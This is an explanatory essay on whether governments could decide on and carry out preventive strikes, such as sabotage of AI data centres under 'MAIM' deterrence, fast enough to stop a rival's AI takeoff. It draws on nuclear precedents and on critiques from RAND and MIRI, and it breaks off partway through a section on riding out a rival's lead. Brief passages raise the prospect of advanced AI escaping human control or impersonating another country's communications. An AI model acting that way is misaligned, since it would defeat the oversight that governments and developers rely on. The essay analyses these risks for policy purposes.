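# How long governments take to decide on and carry out preventive strikes, and whether an AI takeoff would leave them time

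## What a preventive strike is, and what has to be timed

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability that it does not yet have. The United States carried one out on 22 June 2025, when it struck three Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel began its own attack on Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel-Iran Conflict, U.S. Strikes, and Ceasefire* (2025). But American engineers and planners had worked for some 15 years on the bombs that hit Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and on the plans for using them, according to the Department of Defense's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025).

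The difference between nine days and 15 years also matters for AI. Some researchers expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, and progress to then speed up so much that one country could pull far ahead of the rest within a few years, or even months. A rival government that saw this coming might want to stop it by force. Whether it could do so in time depends on how long governments take to decide on and carry out such an attack, and on how long the burst of AI progress would last.

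Nobody has attacked an AI project for this reason, so the evidence on how fast governments act has to come from the nearest cases, which are attacks on nuclear programmes: Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981, its destruction of the al-Kibar reactor in Syria in 2007, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and set off a regional war, and limited strikes were still going on in September (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Conflict with Iran*, 2026).

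### Prevention and preemption

Strategists distinguish a preventive strike from a preemptive one, which is meant to forestall an attack believed to be imminent. The standard example of preemption is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria because it believed its neighbours were about to launch a coordinated assault. The standard example of prevention is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapon then, but Israel expected it to use the reactor to make one later.

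A government attacks preemptively when it thinks a war is about to start and wants to strike first. In a preventive strike, the danger may be years away, and the government attacks because it expects the balance of strength to shift against it. A government considering a preventive strike must therefore predict what its rival will be able to do and want to do, which is harder than spotting an army on the move. It also has a reason to wait, since diplomacy or a change of government may remove the danger without a fight. International lawyers generally accept truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but reject most preventive ones.

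In practice, people blur the distinction between "preemptive" and "preventive." The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both, and so do some writers on AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect states to threaten to "preemptively sabotage" rival AI projects, and they compare this with American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear development. They use the word because they think a state would see a rival's sole possession of vastly superhuman AI as an imminent threat to its existence. By the older definitions, though, both cases are preventive, because the attacker fears a capability that is still being developed, and no enemy attack is under way or about to begin.

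AI blurs the distinction between preventive and preemptive strikes. A strike against it would be preventive, because governments would have to guess about a capability that does not exist yet, but they might have as little time to act as in a crisis where armies are already mobilising.

### Three intervals and a closing date

The time a preventive strike takes has three parts. The *warning delay* runs from the start of the threatening development until a rival government recognises it. Secrecy lengthens this delay, and so does misreading the evidence. A government can have good photographs of a building site for a long time without knowing what the building is for. *Decision time* runs from that recognition to the leader's final order to strike. *Execution time* runs from the final order to the first weapon landing.

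How long a strike takes to carry out depends largely on distance and equipment. The B-2 bombers that attacked Fordow flew from Missouri and back without landing. The round trip took more than 36 hours, according to the Department of Defense, so the outbound flight alone took most of a day. Forces based closer to a target need less time. A cyberattack requires no flight, but someone must already have found a way into the target's computers.

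Decision time is much harder to measure. It includes studying intelligence, arguments among ministers and attempts at diplomacy, and much of it may be deliberate waiting. The United States had been in indirect talks with Iran since April 2025. On 19 June President Trump said that a decision about "whether or not to go" would come within two weeks, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the United States bombed Iran two days later, Washington time. Historians can therefore measure how long a government took to decide, but it may have needed much less time.

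Preparation has no interval of its own because it can overlap with the others. A *contingency plan* is a military plan drawn up and kept ready before any decision to use it, and work on one can begin before a threat is recognised and continue for as long as leaders hesitate. Fordow is an extreme case, which General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described at a press conference. According to the transcript published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2025), the Pentagon's body of experts on deeply buried targets, one of the agency's officers saw secret intelligence in 2009 on what looked like a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. He and a colleague studied the site for more than 15 years before the order to strike came. They concluded that the United States had no weapon able to destroy it, and worked with industry to develop one.

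The United States took about 16 years to strike if we count from that briefing in 2009, but nine days if we count from 13 June 2025, when Israel's attack made an old problem urgent.

Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. The long one is a rough guide to how much time a government may need when it starts with nothing and the target requires a weapon that nobody has built. The two officers were not rushing to meet a deadline, so a government in a hurry could presumably have gone faster. The short count shows how quickly a government can act once the weapon, the plan and trained crews exist. Anyone who applies either number to AI is assuming, often without saying so, that a government would have a similar amount ready when it became alarmed.

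How long a government has to decide and act depends on the *closing date*, the date after which a strike would no longer work or would do unacceptable harm. At Osirak this was the day the reactor went into operation. Israel's government said it had learned of two possible dates, the beginning of July 1981 and the beginning of September. Israel attacked in June. Bombs would still have wrecked the reactor once it was operating, but Israel argued that they would also have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, which no Israeli government could have contemplated. Some legal scholars, with Osirak in mind, have since proposed that a state should be allowed to strike when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, even if no enemy attack is imminent. This would give the closing date legal weight it has not traditionally had.

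A government acts on its own estimate of when the window for a strike will close, and that estimate may be wrong. The government will attack hastily or needlessly if the estimate is too early, and will hit a target that no longer matters if it is too late.

The arithmetic is simple. Write W for the warning delay, D for decision time, E for execution time, and C for the time from the start of the development to its closing date. A strike comes in time if

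W + D + E < C.

Suppose a rival's AI project needs 12 months to get from its first threatening step to the point where force is useless. If another government takes four months to notice and its aircraft need two days, its leaders have just under eight months to decide. If the project needs only three months, the same government learns of the danger a month too late, and deciding faster would not help. A government that has identified the threat and debated its response before the project takes its first threatening step has already completed most of W and D by then.

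### What an AI takeoff is

For AI, the length of C depends mostly on the length of the takeoff. An *AI takeoff* is the period in which AI that automates its own research advances from roughly human level to far beyond it. AI companies improve their systems by writing software, running experiments on large numbers of chips, and choosing which experiments to run next. If AI can do this work, each better system speeds up the research that produces the next one.

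The most detailed public forecasts of this process come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines several milestones in the process, three of which matter most for the timing of a strike.

An *Automated Coder* (AC) is an AI that can replace all of a leading AI company's human programmers. In a 2026 update, which treats this milestone as still ahead, the AI Futures Project's test is whether the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People would still direct the research at that point, because an AC could write the code for an experiment without having "research taste", the forecasters' term for knowing which experiments are worth running.

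A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) has research taste as good as the best human researcher's and can replace all of the company's human researchers. From then on, the AI improves itself without needing human help.

*Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as "much better" if its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

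The last stretch, from SAR to ASI, might not be quick. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a company has a limited number of chips for experiments. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh these limits, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before; otherwise, progress slows until the company can get more computing power. In the group's simulations, the outcomes range from reaching ASI some months after SAR to a speedup that fades.

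The length of a takeoff, like that of a strike, depends on where the count starts. Counting from AC to ASI rather than from SAR to ASI adds the months or years in which AI writes all the code while people still choose the experiments. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same events on the same dates and still give different lengths for the takeoff. Since the 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. This is the right assumption for timing a strike, because a potential attacker wants to know how long the takeoff would last without intervention.

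### Why a rival might turn to force

Rivals would fear that a takeoff would end with one country holding a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe it as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not put up significant resistance. The argument that superintelligence would give a country this advantage is that it would speed up invention. A country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could have them build still better AI and work on cyberattack, battlefield strategy and new weapons, until it found a way to escape nuclear retaliation.

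Many specialists doubt this. Even partly successful nuclear retaliation would be a catastrophe for the side that provoked it, and Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a set of demanding technical conditions would all have to hold before the expected damage fell to a bearable level. Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader's advantage might stay small, or that a rival might steal the leading model.

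The risk of war, however, may depend more on what rivals believe than on what is technically possible. Patell and Guest argue that a government may be tempted to attack if it thinks its country's survival is at stake, even if the advantage it fears could never have materialised. The leading country's promises of good behaviour would be hard to believe, because a country that means well today may have different leaders by the time it holds overwhelming power, and an aggressive one would make the same promises and wait. Hendrycks and Khoja see another motive to attack, which is the fear that the developer might lose control of what it had built. Even the leading country's allies would share that motive.

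All this pushes a fearful government to act early. By definition, force no longer works against a country with a decisive strategic advantage, so a strike would have to come before the country gains one. The window could close sooner, for example if the developer moved its work into hardened underground sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could turn the temptation to attack into a form of deterrence, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by threatening each other with sabotage of any project that seeks AI dominance.

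Analysts disagree about whether a government could act before the closing date. Wildeford and Delaney are sceptical. They argue that a rival would have trouble seeing how far an AI project had got and might not be confident enough of the danger to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated AI research to take months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time for rivals to disrupt it. Another view is that governments would be held back more by reluctance than by slowness. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, which lends support to this view.

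## The view that governments decide too slowly

On this view, a takeoff lasting only weeks or a few months would be over before any government decided to stop it. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, about six months after discovering it, and took years to strike Iraq's Osirak reactor. The flights took only hours. Most of the remaining time went to checking the intelligence, trying diplomacy, and persuading doubtful ministers and allies. A rival's faster progress would not speed up that work, so a government would need about as long to decide about an AI project as it once needed for a reactor.

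In the inequality above, C shrinks while D stays the same. If D is six months, a government facing a three-month takeoff will act too late even if it notices the danger on the first day.

### Why the steps might not shrink

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a general reason to think governments would decide too slowly. They expect AI to speed up technology much more than it speeds up people. They first imagine the past century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people would not really think ten times faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology advancing as it did while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They allow that superintelligent advisers might help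 a great deal, but still expect human brains and the fixed schedules of institutions to slow decisions down.

The mismatch would get worse as the takeoff went on. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if recent estimates of the returns to research hold and no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If a cabinet then deliberated for six months, the project it was considering striking would meanwhile make at least five years' worth of progress at today's pace. The cabinet's intelligence reports would be out of date before analysts had finished confirming them, and the rival would have a strong reason to prolong negotiations. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers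 at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that normal policymaking could not keep up and that governments must prepare in advance.

But the missile crisis also counts against the argument. President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba six days after learning of the Soviet missiles, so a frightened government can review intelligence, debate its options and contact allies in under a week. Deciding even faster makes for worse decisions. Robert Kennedy, who took part, wrote afterwards that a course chosen within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

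In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a government that sees signs its rival is close to an AI breakthrough but cannot be sure. It can wait for better intelligence and perhaps lose its chance to act, or attack and perhaps start a war over a misreading. Arnold thinks progress will probably come in rapid spurts, too quick for spies and inspectors to follow. His extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which lasts minutes to days, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*. A cabinet could respond that quickly only if it had decided in advance what to do.

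### Why a nuclear launch is easier to answer

During the Cold War, governments did prepare to decide within minutes how to answer a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, in order to test whether MAIM, with its threats of sabotage, could work in the same way. These conditions help to explain why leaders could hope to act so fast. Wildeford and Delaney judge that AI fails four of them and may fail the other three.

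| Condition that nuclear deterrence meets | AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A clear red line | Fails: progress is gradual, with no event as unmistakable as a launch |
| An attack that the victim sees coming | Fails: a developer could hide or disperse its work, and outsiders could misjudge even an open project |
| A known attacker | Fails: an AI could imitate another country's code and communications |
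| Forces that survive a first strike and can retaliate | Uncertain: nobody knows what an attack by advanced AI could disable |
| A response that almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain: a developer could rebuild or move its work after sabotage |
| Weapons that stay under their owner's control | Uncertain: advanced AI might escape human control |
| Rivals who all understand the rules | Fails: states do not yet operate by the logic of MAIM |

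The lack of a red line slows a decision most. A country could move towards superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war, a tactic that strategists call "salami slicing". Unlike after a nuclear launch, ministers would have to argue about when to respond, and they might have to reopen that argument with every new model.

Governments would also have to change their minds about what counts as aggression. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Before striking, leaders would have to nearly reverse that judgement and be very confident that superintelligence was a decisive weapon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think that policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence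 are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Israeli ministers in 1981 and 2007 did not need persuading that an atomic bomb would work, but an official who wanted to stop an AI project would have to convince colleagues that superintelligence was possible, and then that this project was about to reach it.

Some rows of the table matter less than they seem to. Hendrycks and Khoja object that Wildeford and Delaney hold MAIM to the standards of retaliation, when its purpose is to disrupt a project before anyone can use the result. A state that sabotages a project in progress does not have to survive a first strike or work out who attacked it. That is a good answer on attribution and surviving forces, but it does not solve the problems of seeing the danger and agreeing on what it means, which are the ones that take time.

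### MIRI's case for an earlier threshold

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. He expects that stage to last months and be visible to rivals. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this line comes too late. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, and it does not object to force as such. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

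Abecassis sets out seven conditions for any kind of deterrence. There must be a red line that the rival would cross before reaching the dangerous act, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must believe that the state has both the means and the will to act on its threat. The threatened penalty must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must be one that penalties can influence.

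MAIM's weakest point is its red line. Abecassis regards the start of fully automated research as the last possible moment to react. A company can use AI that writes software on its own without alarming anyone, but Abecassis fears that this is only a short step from, say, a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. A state would have to watch a rival very closely and respond very quickly to catch it taking that step, which Abecassis calls "practically unattainable".

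Moving the line back slightly, to AI that could automate research if its owners let it, does not help much. A model that is unusually good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, whether or not its makers intended that. The makers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but Abecassis considers this circular, because the government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

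Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects. Abecassis has yet to see a game in which this halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is small. This is a serious weakness for deterrence, since a state that hopes to dominate the world may accept a delay. But if early sabotage sets a project back by three months, leaders have three more months to decide whether to take stronger action.

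Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, and they change slowly because, as Chan and colleagues note, hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. C would then be measured in years, so a government that needed six months to decide would still have time to act. The serious drawback is that such a line is meant to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, and Abecassis accepts that the world would have to wait longer for some of its benefits. MIRI's later treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rests on similar reasoning. It favours conservative limits over the risk of overshooting the dangerous threshold, since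 nobody knows where that threshold lies.

An early red line would shorten the warning delay, but it might lengthen the debate that follows. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and shops. Ministers might debate for a very long time whether to bomb one because of what it could eventually lead to, and the rival might guess that they would. Fred Ikle saw the same difficulty in Cold War arms control. He wrote in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a state considering breaking an agreement unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

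### What the argument has to assume

The argument holds only if the takeoff is short. If a government notices the danger at once and then takes six months to decide, as Israel did over Syria, its strike comes too late only if the takeoff is over in about six months. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the takeoff lasting months to years, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that China would probably have time to notice and respond to an American takeoff of that length. But the argument still holds at the lower end of that range.

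If the takeoff lasts longer than that, governments would be too slow only if the warning came late. But signs may appear well before the takeoff. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. However, a company could stop publishing such figures, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of the automation could happen where outsiders can't see it.

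This view also assumes that the government has prepared little and starts deliberating only after a warning. The best reply is that a government can do much of the work beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Delaney suggests drawing up contingency plans for war, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project, but still thinks they might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to give the order.

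## The view that a prepared government can strike in time

Israel may not have needed the six months it took to decide on its strike against Syria's reactor, since a government that thinks it has time will use it. American presidents acted within days when they faced urgent crises over Cuba in 1962 and Iran in 2025.

On this view, a government could do most of the slow work years before a takeoff. Spies can find out where a rival trains its largest models, officers can draw up plans and keep them current, and ministers can debate what would justify an attack. When the warning came, little would remain except for the leader to give the order and for forces to carry out the attack, which would take hours or days.

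To put this into the inequality, split decision time D into P, the work that a government can do in advance, and L, the time that its leader needs after the warning. An unprepared government strikes in time only if W + P + L + E < C. A government that has already finished P needs only

W + L + E < C.

Suppose a takeoff lasts three months, and a government needs a month to notice it, five months to prepare, a week for the leader's decision and two days for the attack. If the government starts preparing only after it notices the takeoff, it will be more than three months late. If it has prepared in advance, it will have about seven weeks to spare. But if the takeoff lasts only three weeks, even a prepared government will be too late, because the takeoff will end before the government notices it.

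### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategy built on this idea is MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They argued against a proposal that the United States race to superintelligence through a new Manhattan Project. They thought China would not wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI.

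Under MAIM, the major powers threaten one another's AI projects. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which accompanied the paper, suggests that if China came close to an AI that can keep improving itself, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably respond in the same way to an American project. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, so it would lose little by stopping everyone else.

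If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck its superintelligence project has less reason to start it. Nuclear deterrence is similar but depends less on timing, because a country whose missiles survive an attack can still retaliate afterwards. Sabotage is useless once the rival has superintelligence, so the threat won't deter a rival that expects the sabotage to come too late.

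The possible responses form an escalation ladder. At the bottom, a state only spies on the rival project. It can then covertly sabotage the work, so that the AI turns out worse than its makers hoped, or move on to open cyberattacks against data centres and their power supply. Physical attacks on those facilities come next, and then wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

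The lower steps matter most to a government that is short of time. A president can approve a covert operation on weaker evidence than an air raid would require, and without first preparing the public. If the operation slows the rival project, the government has longer to debate what to do next. The rival's reaction may also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state confirms its intentions are belligerent if it ignores demands for openness and hardens its project against attack, even after others have begun to escalate. Their argument is only partly convincing, since a government with harmless intentions would also tighten its security after being hacked.

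Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. This could also save time, because ministers would have to agree before any crisis on what they were threatening and why.

However, Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the threat has to be precise. They note that American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. A vague red line may be enough to deter a rival, but it does not help a government act quickly, because ministers will still have to decide whether the rival has crossed it.

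Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend building large data centres far from cities, which would make an attack less deadly and perhaps easier to order. Bombing a data centre would not spread radioactive fallout, as bombing a working reactor might, so the deadline for a strike would depend mainly on how fast the AI was improving and how well its owners could protect it.

### Whether MAIM already exists

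Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the "default regime" because it rests on weaknesses that exist whether or not anyone signs a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja list several of these weaknesses: the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

A country could try to remove these weaknesses by building its data centres underground, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, which would add several years. Rivals could notice the construction and respond before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would like governments to agree not to build such fortifications, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972.

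But a project can be vulnerable without anyone having threatened it. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks acknowledged that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming that China currently thought this way. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones, but they gave no evidence for this.

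A government that could sabotage a rival but has never considered doing so still needs time to prepare. It may have skilled hackers and good satellites, but its ministers have not yet agreed on what would lead them to use force.

Hendrycks hoped the paper would help with this. He told Frazier that AI might soon become a much more prominent issue, and that when people began asking what to do, there would be "at least something lying around". He thought that White House technology staff already understood the subject fairly well but that Congress was further behind.

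### How much time and warning MAIM assumes

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume that competitors will "maim their project before it nears completion". To do so, the competitors would have to recognise the project and act while it is unfinished.

Hendrycks told Frazier that a state that set AI to work on improving itself might have superintelligence "a year later". He said OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers at the time, while a company with AI that was good at research could run 100,000 copies of it, each working at 100 times human speed. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, he predicted that fully automated AI research "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

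If the process takes a year, a prepared government has time for a slow warning and several weeks of argument, but if it takes two months, the government must notice within weeks. MAIM therefore depends as much on the process being "discernible" as on it taking "months".

Hendrycks expected rivals to notice an AI project. He told Frazier that satellites would spot a giant data centre in the desert, and that people would wonder where several hundred leading researchers had gone. He also called the United States "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence. But these arguments apply better to an American project than to a Chinese one. He wanted the United States to improve its own spying, and the TIME article also called for more surveillance of rival AI programmes.

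A government also needs to know how much progress its own AI companies have made. Hendrycks imagined a case in which the CIA tells the White House about a big new Chinese project, officials ask how American companies compare, and nobody knows because the government no longer requires them to report their progress. The president would then have to find out whether China was ahead before deciding whether to stop the project. A reporting rule adopted in advance would avoid that delay.

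If Abecassis is right that the final stage could be too short for governments to react, Hendrycks and Khoja would fall back on an earlier red line, enforced through inspections. This is a stronger reply than their appeal to longer projections, because it would still work if those projections were wrong. But governments would need to have the inspections running before the takeoff started.

### Self-defence or aggression

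Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will prepare for sabotage even if few officials expect superintelligence, since a military cyber command "does not need much excuse" to develop attacks on AI data centres. This is convincing for espionage and cyberattacks. But a government would still have to authorise the attack itself, and it would need a much stronger justification for a missile strike on another nuclear power.

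Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, have called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They see the country seeking total dominance as the aggressor, and those who threaten its project as trying to preserve a balance of power. They argue that sabotage could be proportionate if a rival's success might end the nuclear stalemate that has kept the great powers from destroying each other.

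This is a reasonable answer if the rival is trying to dominate the world, but the attacker might not know that. A company could automate its research to sell better software, and its government might have no plan to use the results against anyone. The fear that the developer might lose control of its AI partly answers this objection, because it would give other countries a reason to intervene without proving hostile intent. They would still have to believe the danger was real.

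Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to come to accept sabotage of AI projects as they understand the stakes, and then to have little trouble justifying it at home and abroad. They note that threatening to destroy whole countries to keep the peace would have sounded absurd in 1930 but became normal policy after the invention of nuclear weapons. If governments come to accept sabotage before a takeoff, leaders will have one less argument to settle during it, but if only the takeoff itself persuades them, the change may come too late to save any time.

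### Targets, warning and a leader willing to act

A prepared government has to know its targets beforehand. A large data centre is hard to hide, but finding one does not reveal what is running inside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and suggest using inspections to do so. Without inspections, a government could plan to attack the wrong building. It would also have to revise its plan whenever the developer moved its work to another site.

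Cyberattacks raise a similar problem, because a government can lose its way into a rival's computers when their security improves. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to a race, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that large, state-backed projects will probably be much better protected than today's companies. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Leaders would then have lost the options they could order most quickly and with the least risk of war.

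Early warning is just as important, and Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM depends on it more than its proponents admit. Delaney, who expects China to notice in time, concedes that a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could surprise it, but thinks this unlikely because AI progress has been fairly steady. Delaney also points out that a very slow takeoff might never give the United States a decisive advantage. China would then have less reason to attack, even with plenty of time.

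Finally, the leader must be willing to give the order while the evidence is still incomplete, and fear might make this easier. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a rival's first strike, even unjustified ones, could make governments "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. A well-prepared government can therefore also make a mistake more quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to "early or miscalculated escalation", but argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They hope that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce it.

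## The view that reluctance matters more than speed

A government can have W + D + E < C and still not strike. Its spies may have warned it in time and its aircraft may be ready, but its leader may expect the attack to fail or to start a war worse than the danger it was meant to remove. On this view, most governments that could stop a rival's AI project in time would hold back.

The view rests on two kinds of evidence. Analysts at RAND have studied what would push a state into attacking over AI, and they think such an attack is unlikely. Historians have found that governments often considered bombing a rival's nuclear programme but seldom did it.

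### When a preventive attack looks worthwhile

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) treat the question as political and assume that rapid technical progress continues. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. RAND later published a revised version of their working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the paper's four variables in a newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025).

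The first variable is the shift in power that a government expects. A small or temporary shift is not worth a war. According to the RAND report, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, a country that is behind can expect to catch up.

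A government must also believe that force would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, destroying them might set a rival back a long way. RAND proposes spreading the work over many hardened sites with spare capacity, so that the work could continue if a few were destroyed. Even a successful raid might achieve little, because copies of the trained model could survive elsewhere, as could the people who know how to build the next one.

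War would also be dangerous, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

The last variable is how inevitable a conflict seems. Leaders may prefer to fight now if they expect to fight the rival eventually, or to face intolerable demands once it is stronger. They have much less reason to if they expect the two countries to coexist.

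Leaders would therefore start a preventive war only if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. In that case, according to the RAND report, "they might roll the iron dice". But a rival dangerous enough to justify an attack will usually be able to hit back. After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

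They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A likely reason is that a country with AGI knows what the technology can do and may feel strong enough to survive retaliation, while a country that is behind would have to risk war over a capability it has never seen. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a strike by a frightened laggard to stop the leader, which most concerns MAIM's supporters, is the less likely of the two. The leader would also face a different deadline, since it would have to strike before its rival catches up.

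### Why RAND's critics doubt that MAIM's threats are credible

Three other RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), questioned whether governments would carry out the sabotage that MAIM requires them to threaten. Their commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, came out in March 2025, the same month that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM. Mazarr summarised their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

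They think the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Like Wildeford and Delaney, they see no clear red line and doubt that intelligence would be good enough to justify a war. They add that the threat would probably not deter a country that expected to finish first.

The figure of hundreds of targets is a strong objection to any plan to destroy a whole country's AI industry. It is a weaker objection to stopping a single project that does most of its work in a few very large data centres. It also has little bearing on the covert sabotage near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder.

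Rehman and colleagues also worry about the opposite danger, that governments would be too quick to act. If governments did adopt MAIM, each would watch the other's AI work with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This seems to conflict with their first objection, that a government might be too cautious to carry out its threat. But both could be true at different times, since the threat might look empty in a calm year and leaders might become much readier to act on it in a crisis.

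Mazarr's essay adds a reason to expect the calm to last. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with some fields advancing faster than others. Scientists will still have to check discoveries, and factories will still have to make products, so many advantages will take years to matter. If so, leaders would never face a day when their only choices were to strike or submit. Mazarr notes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

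The argument depends on the takeoff being slow, and Mazarr accepts that "a single, profound threshold" could change how both sides think.

### Riding out a rival's lead

A government that finds striking too dangerous and doing nothing frightening needs another option. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. Karl Mueller was also one of MAIM's three critics.

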